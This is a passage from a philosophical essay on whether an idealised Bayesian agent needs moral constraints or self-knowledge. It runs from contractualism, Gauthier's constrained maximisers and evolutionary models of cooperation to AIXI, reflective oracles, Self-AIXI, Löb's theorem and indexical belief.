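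This account explains promises well. If rules only approximated the greatest total welfare, we should break a promise whenever doing so helped one person more than it hurt the other. Most people think we need the other person's agreement to break a promise, or at least good reason to believe they would agree.

In the best-known experiments on the theory, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the neighbour's house blue. In the first study in *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), 360 people judged ten kinds of damage, from a repainted mailbox to a demolished house. Some read that the stranger offered $100, others that he offered as much as $1 million, and one group that he threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people estimated how much money Hank would want before allowing the same damage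 to his own property.

People were more willing to accept the damage as the offer rose, and less willing as the compensation someone would want rose, whereas a strict rule against altering other people's property would make all these offers unacceptable. Both trends fit imagined bargaining, since a large offer leaves enough to compensate the neighbour, but they fit welfare maximisation equally well. The researchers therefore also asked how much Hank should pay his neighbour. If people imagined a bargain, some should say the cost of the damage and others half the money, while people maximising the total welfare of two equally wealthy neighbours should nearly always say half. The researchers conclude that neither a rule-based model nor a total-welfare model can explain their data.

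The stories were deliberately fantastic, so that participants would have no ready-made answer. They are therefore a fair test of how people judge cases that their rules do not fit, but they reveal less about where the rules came from. The theory also predicts that people will question a rule when they expect to gain personally from an exception. Yudkowsky would distrust their judgement in exactly that situation, and a person who wants an exception can easily imagine that the neighbour would agree.

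In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two supposedly rational bargaining outcomes, and over 80 per cent called one of them immoral. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory cannot easily explain moral judgements about animals and people not yet born, who cannot bargain. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds that computing capacity alone does not determine which method of moral judgement people use.

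Levine and colleagues had already said that they do not claim to explain why people condemn acts without victims, or why many think it wrong to pay a desperate worker very little even if the worker accepts. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, their reply to the commentaries, Levine, Chater and colleagues say that they have revised the theory in response. They group their answers under extensions, challenges and wider applications.

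If the theory is right about some rules, a perfect Bayesian agent could do without the shortcuts. It would still have to reach agreements with agents who wanted other things, and those agents would have to believe it would keep its side. The theory mostly assumes that neither side can back out alone, and leaves cases without enforcement to future work. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, say that the theory starts too late, because people first have to find partners they can rely on. Unlimited computing power does not solve that problem.

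### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent has reason to become one that keeps its agreements. Suppose two people meet once, and each can cooperate or cheat. Each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 1 and the other gets 0.

Cheating brings an extra 1/3 whatever the other person does. Two perfect maximisers whose choices do not affect each other will therefore both cheat and get 1/3 each, although both would prefer 2/3. Neither has miscalculated, so more memory or speed would not help them.

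Gauthier called such agents straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate too, even when it could get more by cheating, but not with others. If everyone's character were visible, constrained maximisers would get a utility of 2/3 from one another, and straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1/3. Straightforward maximisers would do better if character were completely hidden. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

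Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it gets exploited with probability q. Otherwise, both sides get 1/3.

| | Meets a constrained maximiser (probability r) | Meets a straightforward maximiser (probability 1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 2/3 with probability p, otherwise 1/3 | 0 with probability q, otherwise 1/3 |
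| Straightforward maximiser | 1 with probability q, otherwise 1/3 | 1/3 |

The expected utilities are therefore

EU(constrained) = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

EU(straightforward) = 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays when the first is larger. Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3 gives rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. We can rearrange this to rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, 1/r is 2, so p has to be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximisers. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers expect about 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the figures are about 0.42 and 0.43, so straightforward maximisers do better.

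The threshold also depends on how common constrained maximisers are. If they make up nine tenths of the population, p must be a little more than twice q, but if they make up one tenth, p must be more than eleven times q. The argument explains how constraint could persist better than it explains how constraint could start, unless the first constrained maximisers mostly dealt with one another.

One objection is that an agent may benefit from having a disposition even if acting on it is irrational. A constrained maximiser who has already won the other person's trust could still get more by cheating. Whatever this means for rationality, it makes little difference to evolution, which can favour a disposition for its overall effects, even if some of the acts it leads to lower the agent's payoff.

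A more damaging objection is that, even if Gauthier's argument succeeds, it gives a perfect agent only the constraints that make it an attractive partner, and many of our moral constraints go further. The philosopher Peter Danielson pointed out that some agents would cooperate with anyone, and that an agent could do better than a constrained maximiser by exploiting them and cooperating only with those who insist on it. Gauthier accepted that morality based on mutual benefit does not cover animals or people who cannot contribute anything.

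### The hitchhiker and the honest face

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a similar problem in which a life is at stake. You are stranded in a desert and offer a passing driver a reward for taking you home. You are a poor liar, and both of you know that once you are home, paying him will do you no good. If you always do what is best for yourself, he will see that you won't pay and drive off. He would rescue someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

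*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a version without a promise, in which a perfect predictor saves only those travellers who will afterwards pay it one cent. The post compares natural selection to this predictor, since only minds with suitable dispositions survive. On its account, we experience these dispositions as a feeling that we should do something, even when we cannot name any future benefit. Its example is parents who make great sacrifices to look after their children.

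The comparison is loose. Natural selection doesn't predict anything, and a parent's care benefits the parent's genes through ordinary cause and effect, by keeping alive the children who carry them. A commenter on the post thought the hitchhiker's case didn't need a new decision theory either. If natural selection gave us a dislike of breaking promises and faces that make us bad liars, the driver can read the traveller's face, and the traveller will pay to avoid the unpleasantness of breaking a promise.

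The economist Robert Frank had already developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), where he argued that emotions commit us to acts that would not otherwise benefit us. In one example, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth $200. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court, so an owner who cared only about money would not go, and a thief who knew this would take the briefcase. An owner known for his temper would go to court anyway, so his briefcase is less likely to be stolen. Guilt similarly helps people keep promises by making betrayal unpleasant even when nobody would find out.

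These emotions protect or attract people only if others can detect them. Frank thought that blushes, expressions and tones of voice help because they are hard to fake, but reading them takes effort. He used this to explain why honest and dishonest people coexist. Using Gauthier's payoffs, suppose cooperators can check partners, which lowers their payoff by 1/6 but guarantees finding another cooperator. This leaves 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. Trusting a partner at random gives 2/3 multiplied by the share of cooperators, which is also 1/2 when that share is three quarters. If cooperators are more common than this, they stop checking, and cheats exploit them and multiply. If they are less common, they check, so cheats can deal only with one another and decline.

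Frank and two colleagues later let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-off game of this sort in private. The players predicted one another's choices better than chance, though with many errors. This supports the claim that character is translucent, but we cannot infer from a short talk among students how well our ancestors could detect a practised liar.

It is also unclear why these emotions should be felt. A creature could blush and keep its promises without feeling guilt, just as it could keep weight off an injured leg without feeling pain. In one recent model, however, reports of inner life play a role in the choice of partners.

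### Cooperating without looking

People often judge others by how they decide as well as what they do. A friend who helps at once seems more trustworthy than one who first asks how much trouble it will be. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this in *Cooperate without looking* (2015).

In their game, the first player receives an envelope that contains the size of today's temptation to cheat, which is usually small but occasionally large. She may look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, and then either ends the relationship or continues it. Let a be what the first player gains from each round of cooperation, and w the probability of another round if neither player leaves. If she always cooperates, she can expect a total of a/(1 − w). The temptation is worth c_low with probability p and c_high otherwise. If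 the second player leaves as soon as she looks or cheats, the first player does best to cooperate without looking when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

For example, suppose cooperation brings her 1 a round and the chance of another round is 0.8, so the relationship is worth 5. The temptation is worth 2 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. On average it is worth 3.8, which is less than 5, so she does better by never looking. If she did look and found the temptation worth 20, she would take it.

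Leaving must also be in the second player's interest. Suppose he gains 1 whenever she cooperates and loses 15 whenever she cheats. If she looks at the temptation and cheats only when it is large, he averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 a round, so he is better off leaving.

The forager in the berry example had no reason to refuse a harmless taste, because free information cannot make a lone maximiser worse off on average. Looking is also free in the envelope game, but a player who is seen to look loses her partner. A perfect Bayesian agent would foresee this and leave the envelope closed. It would act like a person of principle who refuses even to consider what she might gain by betrayal, while still maximising its expected utility.

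This works only while the relationship is valuable and others can tell whether the agent looked. A perfect agent that could look in secret would do so. An honest person may refuse to look even in private, and the model can explain this if the habit is hard to switch off or if others are good at detecting exceptions.

### A Kantian term in the utility function

Pruss expected unguided evolution to produce a utility function that maximises reproductive potential. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found that when agents interact in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences, the utility functions that natural selection favours depend on how the agents are paired.

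People tend to interact with relatives and neighbours, so someone with a rare inherited trait is more likely than others to meet people who share it. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ, which is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. For a rare trait inherited from one parent, it is 1/2 between full siblings. They consider agents with the utility function

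u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is the other's, and π is the material payoff, interpretable as expected offspring. The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other agent also played x. The second term, whose weight is κ, resembles Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, evolution favours agents whose κ equals σ, and that agents who behave differently cannot resist invasion by certain newcomers.

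Gauthier's payoffs show why. If everyone else cooperates, an agent with this utility function gets 2/3 from cooperating and (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × 1/3, or 1 − 2κ/3, from cheating, so it cooperates if κ is greater than 1/2. A rare cheat in the same population meets another cheat with probability σ and a cooperator otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − σ) × 1 + σ × 1/3, or 1 − 2σ/3. Cheats therefore spread unless σ is at least 1/2. The two formulas are the same except that σ replaces κ, so an agent whose κ equals σ evaluates cheating as selection would, without knowing anything about genes.

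This result does not depend on recognising honest partners, so it can also explain how the first constrained maximisers emerged. It also fits some of the psychology. When deciding whether to litter or vote, many people ask what would happen if everybody did it, and Levine and colleagues treat this question as a way to predict which rules a community would accept.

How much Kantian concern we should expect depends on how people meet. If they meet almost at random, σ and κ are both close to 0, and the agent will cheat in Gauthier's game. The agent in the theorem also trades off its moral preference against its own payoff. Kant would not have allowed this, and the formula contains no rule that forbids an act whatever the gain.

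### Can a utility function contain a constraint?

These results could be read as showing that a perfect maximiser can have moral constraints as part of its utility function. The commenter who rejected a new decision theory for the hitchhiker wrote that "all of morality is there in the utility function". A maximiser will keep its promises if breaking them has enough disutility.

Whether a disutility works like a moral constraint depends on what it is assigned to. Suppose an agent assigns −100 to every broken promise, whoever breaks it. It will then break one of its own to stop five other people from breaking theirs, which a constraint forbids. We can fix this by assigning the −100 only to promises that the agent itself breaks. If the agent would still break a promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, we can restrict the penalty to promises it breaks now. Expected utility theory allows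 such preferences, though they are very different from a simple list of good and bad states of the world.

The size of the penalty is harder to settle. An agent with a penalty of −100 will break a promise for a gain of 101. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it violates the continuity axiom and gives absurd results when the agent is uncertain. Almost anything the agent does, including staying in bed, carries some small chance of making it break a promise. Every such option then has an expected utility of minus infinity, and Pruss's agent would break the tie by taking whichever came first in lexicographic order.

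Most people's constraints are not absolute, however. They would break a promise to meet a friend if they had to save a drowning child, and they accept a small risk of breaking a promise in return for an ordinary benefit. A large but finite penalty reproduces these choices fairly well. So if we look only at choices, the objection succeeds for most of the constraints people have, though not for absolute ones.

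If utilities are real internal states, valuing something may still differ from being bound by a rule. The LessWrong post compares a hitchhiker who values the predictor's welfare with one who values only his own but decides in a way that gets him rescued, and calls the two explanations observationally equivalent. They are equivalent for this one choice but not in general, because someone who valued the predictor's welfare would also give it money when it had not rescued him. Someone who merely disliked breaking promises would not pay in the post's version, because he made no promise.

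None of this adds a fifth part to Pruss's agent. A constraint that fits into the utility function changes the agent's aims but not its machinery. Pruss would then have to ask why evolved creatures have such aims in addition to an interest in reproducing. The models of recognition and assortative matching are attempts to answer that question.

### Korsgaard and Enoch on agency

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009) that moral commitments come with being an agent at all. A creature that can reflect on its desires has to decide whether a desire gives it a reason to act, rather than simply acting on the strongest one. It decides in light of some idea of who it is, such as a parent or a teacher. Korsgaard thinks these identities matter to us only because we value ourselves as creatures that need reasons. Since people can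 share reasons, she concludes that each of us must value everyone else in the same way.

The last step is the hardest to accept. A parent can value her own children without being committed to valuing anyone else's, and it isn't obvious why valuing one's own capacity for reasons should be different.

David Enoch challenged the whole approach in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He grants for the sake of argument that agents have certain commitments by definition, and imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks them. If we tell the shmagent that its behaviour isn't really action, it can ask why it should care. Similarly, Enoch argues, a person who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anyone may not be playing chess, but this gives her no reason to try for checkmate unless she has a reason to play. Defenders of Korsgaard's approach have replied that we cannot opt out of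 agency, because only an agent can ask why it should be one. Enoch answered that being unable to avoid something does not give us a reason to do it well.

Pruss's agent is a good example of a shmagent, since it never asks whether its utilities give it reasons. Korsgaard could deny that it acts in her sense, but it would still find just as many berries. Her argument applies better to people, because we do reflect. If she is right, moral commitments came with the reflection that limited creatures find useful, and natural selection did not have to favour those commitments separately. But people can have a commitment without noticing it, so she would still need something like Frank's guilt or Alger and Weibull's Kantian term to explain why so many people keep their promises.

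## 2000 to today: ideal agents that must reason about themselves

Korsgaard's argument begins with creatures that reflect, and one good explanation of why they reflect is that thinking takes them time and effort. An agent with unlimited memory and speed might therefore have no reason to think about itself. Since 2000, theorists have had a complete mathematical description of such an agent, so they can examine this idea closely. Whether it is right seems to depend on whether the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

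### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the agent now called AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and treated it at length in a book five years later. AIXI combines two existing theories. Decision theory specifies what an agent should do if it already knows the relevant probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction specifies how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it. AIXI repeats a cycle in which it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r.

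Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the world. U is a machine that can run any program. Given q and a series of actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything AIXI has received so far and the future it is considering. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

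The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle, k, to the last cycle of the agent's life, m. Each Σ sums over the world's possible future responses, weighted by the programs that predict them, and each max picks the best action at that point. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only one cycle remains and two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Pulling the left lever brings a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is. Pulling the right lever brings a reward of 3 if the longer program is correct and nothing if the shorter one is. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one.

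AIXI has the four parts of Pruss's agent, with weighted programs as its database and total reward as its utility. It also has a prior, which Pruss's description leaves open. That prior does not fully solve the problem of the priors, because the length of a program depends on the choice of universal Turing machine U. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that under some choices AIXI will follow an arbitrary policy because it expects no further reward if it deviates.

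No computer can run AIXI, because some programs run forever without printing their next output and no general test can identify them all. Hutter calls the version with a finite lifetime limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI with an infinite lifetime is not even limit-computable. A much simpler approximation of AIXI has learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small version of poker without being told the rules.

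AIXI's formula contains no model of the agent and no step in which the agent examines its own reasoning. Hutter expects many other abilities, including logical reasoning, to emerge if they help AIXI collect reward. He asks whether AIXI would also be self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, and leaves the question open.

### Outside the world it models

AIXI interacts with its world roughly as a player interacts with a video game. Each of its hypotheses about the world is an ordinary program q that takes AIXI's actions as inputs and computes what happens next. The program doesn't compute the actions themselves, and no ordinary program could, so none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI.

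This matters when something can damage the agent. Suppose the forager from the berry example is an AIXI, and a fermented berry would impair its judgement for the rest of the day. AIXI can represent the possibility that the berry will make its legs disobey, since a program that models the environment can ignore the commands it receives. But AIXI cannot foresee giving bad commands, because its formula selects the best action at every later cycle. It therefore lacks the self-knowledge of a person who hands over his car keys before drinking, and more computing power would not provide it.

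AIXI could learn to avoid some dangers. Hutter guesses that it would avoid drugs because they lead to death and so to little reward in the long run. It could learn this if a program that fitted its experience predicted that the rewards would stop. He also imagines AIXI in a humanoid robot, where it would start with almost no knowledge of our world and would run out of battery without a teacher. An agent can't rely on trial and error to learn what would destroy it, because it wouldn't survive the first error.

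Pruss could reply that an agent with damaged judgement is no longer a perfect Bayesian agent, so his description does not cover it. That is a fair point about the definition, but he asks why evolution did not produce something like his agent, and food, injury and illness can alter any brain that evolution produces.

### A picker and a thief

Other agents pose a problem for AIXI even if nothing can damage it. Suppose a berry picker and a thief each choose between two bushes. The thief wants to go where the picker goes, and the picker wants to avoid him. If each could predict the other's choice exactly, the thief would choose the same bush as the picker and the picker would choose a different bush from the thief, which is impossible. If the picker tries to predict the thief by simulating him, she has to simulate his simulation of her, and so on without end.

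Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that agents who play the same game repeatedly can learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually follows. If they also maximise expected utility, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. It is difficult to find a large set of strategies that also contains each agent's best responses to its beliefs about which of those strategies the other follows.

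*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of such a set. Two players repeat a game like Gauthier's, in which each can cooperate or cheat. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone cheats, and then cheat in every later round. With Gauthier's payoffs, a player sure that the other will cooperate this round loses 1/3 by waiting until the next round to cheat, but gains 2/3 if the other is still cooperating then. If the two rounds count equally, waiting is better at least when the chance of that is above one half. The best response is therefore to cooperate for a while and then cheat, which is one of the strategies the other player already considers possible.

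The example fails if the players also consider tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. A player who has cheated and suffered for it may want to cooperate again to see whether the other forgives. No strategy on the list does this. We could add one that does, but that would change the players' beliefs and so their best responses, and the new best responses might also be missing from the list.

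AIXI's list contains every world that an ordinary program can simulate, which excludes any world with another AIXI in it. If two AIXIs met, each would therefore lack a "grain of truth" about the other, meaning that its list would omit the world it was actually in, and they might never learn to predict each other. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two agents cannot both meet this requirement when each is part of the other's environment.

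### Answers that allow for themselves

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proposes a way out of the circle. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. We ask it whether a program T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and it must obey two rules:

if P(T outputs 1) > p, it answers yes

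if P(T outputs 0) > 1 − p, it answers no

When the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way or at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Leike and colleagues consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. If it said yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 only 30 per cent of the time, so the rules would require the oracle to say no every time. The only stable solution is for the oracle to say yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. The picker and the thief can reach a similar balance in which each visits either bush half the time.

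Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They showed that one suitable oracle is limit-computable, so a computer could in principle approximate it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

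The solution works only if all the agents consult the same oracle, which in effect picks one consistent set of mutual expectations for everybody. Real creatures have no such oracle. Something else, such as shared customs, may partly align their expectations, but the theorem doesn't show this.

The 2016 paper also qualifies Pruss's claim that nothing does better than a perfect Bayesian agent. Maximisers that do not know what sort of environment they are in may never learn to act well, even with a grain of truth. A maximiser that suspects an act of causing permanent harm will avoid it, and so never find out that it was harmless. Agents that use Thompson sampling do eventually learn. They pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, act for a time as if it were true, and then pick again. The maximiser is right to be cautious by its own probabilities, but an agent that sometimes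 acts on a less likely hypothesis can end up closer to the best possible play.

### Predicting oneself

An agent can also have beliefs about its own behaviour. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts what it will do in the future much as it predicts everything else. AIXI plans the best action for every situation that might arise in its life. Self-AIXI only asks which action would be best now if it then behaved as it expects to behave:

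a = arg max_a Q(h, a)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and Q(h, a) is the expected reward from doing a and afterwards acting as predicted.

Suppose berries worth 5 grow on the far side of a river, and the walk to the river reduces utility by 1. AIXI assumes that it will cross when it gets there, so it expects 4 from setting out. Self-AIXI has always turned back at rivers, so it gives itself only a 10 per cent chance of crossing. It expects 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 from setting out and stays at home. If it reached the river, it would see that crossing was worth 5 and cross. It would then give itself a higher chance of crossing in future, and once that chance rose above 20 per cent it would choose to set out.

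The example also suggests a problem, because an agent that never sets out will never correct its opinion of itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) agrees with a criticism that the proof of Self-AIXI's long-run success relied on unjustified assumptions. It proposes that the agent occasionally act at random, and proves that with this change its long-run performance is close to the best possible.

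Catt et al. argued that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, but they assumed without proof that the policies it considers include its own. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since shown that reflective oracles can meet this condition. If agents with and without a self-model eventually make the same choices, then the self-model is only a substitute for planning, and Pruss is right that an agent with unlimited computing power could do without it. However, Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

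Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their embedded agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. When the agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, and this information can affect its choices if the universe contains an agent like itself.

Consider Gauthier's game again, and let s be the probability that the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise the other player cooperates half the time. The agent's expected utilities are

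EU(cooperate) = s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3 = (1 + s)/3

EU(cheat) = s × 1/3 + (1 − s) × 2/3 = (2 − s)/3

Cooperating is better than cheating when s is more than one half. When s is 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 0.6 and cheating is worth 0.4. An embedded agent can cooperate because it expects the other agent to reason in the same way, without needing to judge the other's character as Gauthier's agents did.

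A causal decision theorist will object that cheating still brings an extra 1/3 whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict what follows an action from ordinary conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that it is rational to cooperate with a copy. Their results show what embedded agents will do if evidential decision theory is right, and anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can reject that theory.

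They also argue that agents should expect others to be somewhat similar to them, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a second copy adds only a few bits, while a particular unrelated agent of the same length adds another 1,000. The universe with the copy therefore has almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the prior probability of the universe with that particular stranger. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strangers, so together they may be about as probable as the copy.

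Even an agent with unlimited computing power needs this self-model. Without it, the agent can miss the connection between its own choice and its copy's, however well it predicts its surroundings. But the agent only needs to predict its own acts. It doesn't have to ask whether its aims are good, and asking that is a large part of what Korsgaard and Kornblith mean by reflection.

### Trusting a successor

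In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle from mathematical logic for agents that build other agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the act is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule using the same system. Before switching the successor on, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. To prove this, it seems to need the general principle that if T proves an act safe, the act is safe.

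Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T cannot contain such a principle without becoming useless. His proof uses a sentence about itself, which logicians know how to construct:

S: If T proves S, then this berry is safe.

Suppose that T proved S. Proofs in T can be checked within T, so T would also prove that it had proved S, and from these two results it would prove that the berry is safe. This whole argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that if it proves S, it also proves that the berry is safe.

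If we add to T the principle that the berry is safe if T proves it safe, then T can prove that if T proves S, the berry is safe. That statement is S, so T has proved S. By the earlier reasoning, T then also proves that the berry is safe. T could prove a poisonous berry safe in the same way, because the proof uses no information about the berry.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor could only trust one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less. More memory and speed would not help, because Löb's theorem holds however long the proofs are.

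The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. A Bayesian agent only needs to think its successor is very probably right. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that comes to trust its own later probabilities. So the theorem does not show that Pruss's agent is impossible, but it does show that an agent cannot assume it is reliable just because its reasoning is sound.

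### Trusting one's later opinions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this kind of trust in *Belief and the Will* (1984). If you learned that your probability for some claim would be x tomorrow, your probability for it should be x today:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

He called this the principle of Reflection, but it is a condition on probabilities and does not require introspection. The forager with the untested berry satisfies it. There is a 0.38 chance that, after a nibble, its probability that the berry is safe will be about 0.37, and a 0.62 chance that it will be about 0.90. The average is 0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.90, or 0.7, which is its present probability. If the forager is certain that it will conditionalise on the taste, its present opinions will automatically match its expected future opinions. It does need to represent one fact about itself, its later probability.

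The principle gives bad advice to an agent whose later opinions may be faulty. David Christensen's example is a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who knows he is about to take it should not conclude now that he will be able to fly. Likewise, if fermented berries will make the forager 95 per cent sure that every berry is safe, it should keep its present confidence of 70 per cent. Forgetting causes a similar problem, since most of us will be unsure in a year what we ate today.

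A perfect Bayesian agent never forgets and never loses its judgement. If it knows this about itself, it can safely follow van Fraassen's reflection principle and trust its later opinions. Humans have to assess themselves to decide when to trust their later opinions and when to take precautions against them, and this use of self-assessment has little to do with saving time.

### The shopper with the torn sack

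John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his trolley. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he pointed out that he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he straightened the sack only when he came to believe something he would express with the word "I". Replacing "I" with a name or description would not explain why he stopped, unless we added that he believed he was that person.

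If Perry is right that action depends on such thoughts, then anything that acts needs a kind of self-consciousness. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They think the example shows only that people can fail to recognise one thing under two descriptions. Someone who wants Mark Twain's autograph may likewise walk past Samuel Clemens without realising he is Twain, but nobody concludes that the name "Mark Twain" is essential to action. They also argue that an agent could act on entirely third-person beliefs if it were built so that those beliefs led to actions it could perform.

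The forager example supports Perry's critics. The forager compares "eat" with "walk away" and sends the higher-scoring option to its muscles. It doesn't have to think that it is the one who will eat, because its nerves are connected to its own mouth. If this wiring serves the function of the word "I", as a defender of Perry could argue, perhaps rightly, then that function does not require a thought.

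An agent's wiring is not enough if the agent has to find out where it is. Two identical robots might be in rooms that look the same from inside, with a hidden exit on the left in one room and on the right in the other. Neither robot could work out which way to go from a complete description of the building, even one that included both robots. Each needs a probability for being in the left-exit room, which is a belief about itself as well as the building. Meulemans and colleagues partly avoid this question by describing each universe from the position of one "ego-agent", whose actions and observations make up the history. An ideal agent can therefore act without a first-person thought if its designer or body has already settled which agent it is.

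### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents that assign probabilities to their own acts. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should never include such probabilities, and Isaac Levi later summed up a similar view by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument that agents have no probabilities for their own choices is that bets, which Ramsey used to measure probabilities, can change those choices. Suppose the forager would eat the untested berry, but we offer it a bet that pays 5 if it leaves the berry alone. Leaving the berry is now worth more than eating it, so the forager leaves it. We have changed its choice without measuring how likely it thought that choice was. Alan Hájek and other critics answer that this makes bets a bad way to measure such probabilities, but doesn't show that the agent has none.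 A person can be nearly sure that she will order coffee and still choose it.

Levi's other argument is harder to answer. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally, and certain which option is rational, it is also certain that it will not take the others. He thinks that they are then no longer options for it. In evidential decision theory, the same problem appears in the arithmetic. The probability of an outcome given an act is

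P(o | A) = P(o and A) / P(A)

and if P(A) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 divided by 0. An agent that is certain it will eat the berry cannot work out what would happen if it walked away, so it has nothing to compare with eating. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every sequence of its own actions some probability above zero. They note that agents with a wide enough range of hypotheses generally meet this requirement.

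But this is hard to reconcile with the ideal of a perfect Bayesian agent, which is certain of whatever follows from its evidence. If its evidence included a full description of itself and its surroundings, it seems the agent could deduce what it was about to do. An evidential agent must therefore lack either full knowledge of itself or the ability to draw every conclusion from that knowledge. Causal decision theory avoids the division by zero because it does not condition on the act. Levi would still say that an act is not an option if the agent is certain not to perform it.

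Freedom, which Pruss included in his list without explanation, may belong here. In the comments, he says that he believes in souls that are responsible for what living bodies do, and he agrees that free human choices would be unlikely to match the movements of a soulless heap of particles. He also suggests that perhaps only moral agents have free will, and that experience may have no effects in other animals. If freedom means that a choice does not follow from anything settled beforehand, his perfect Bayesian agent lacks it, because its probabilities and utilities determine what it does.

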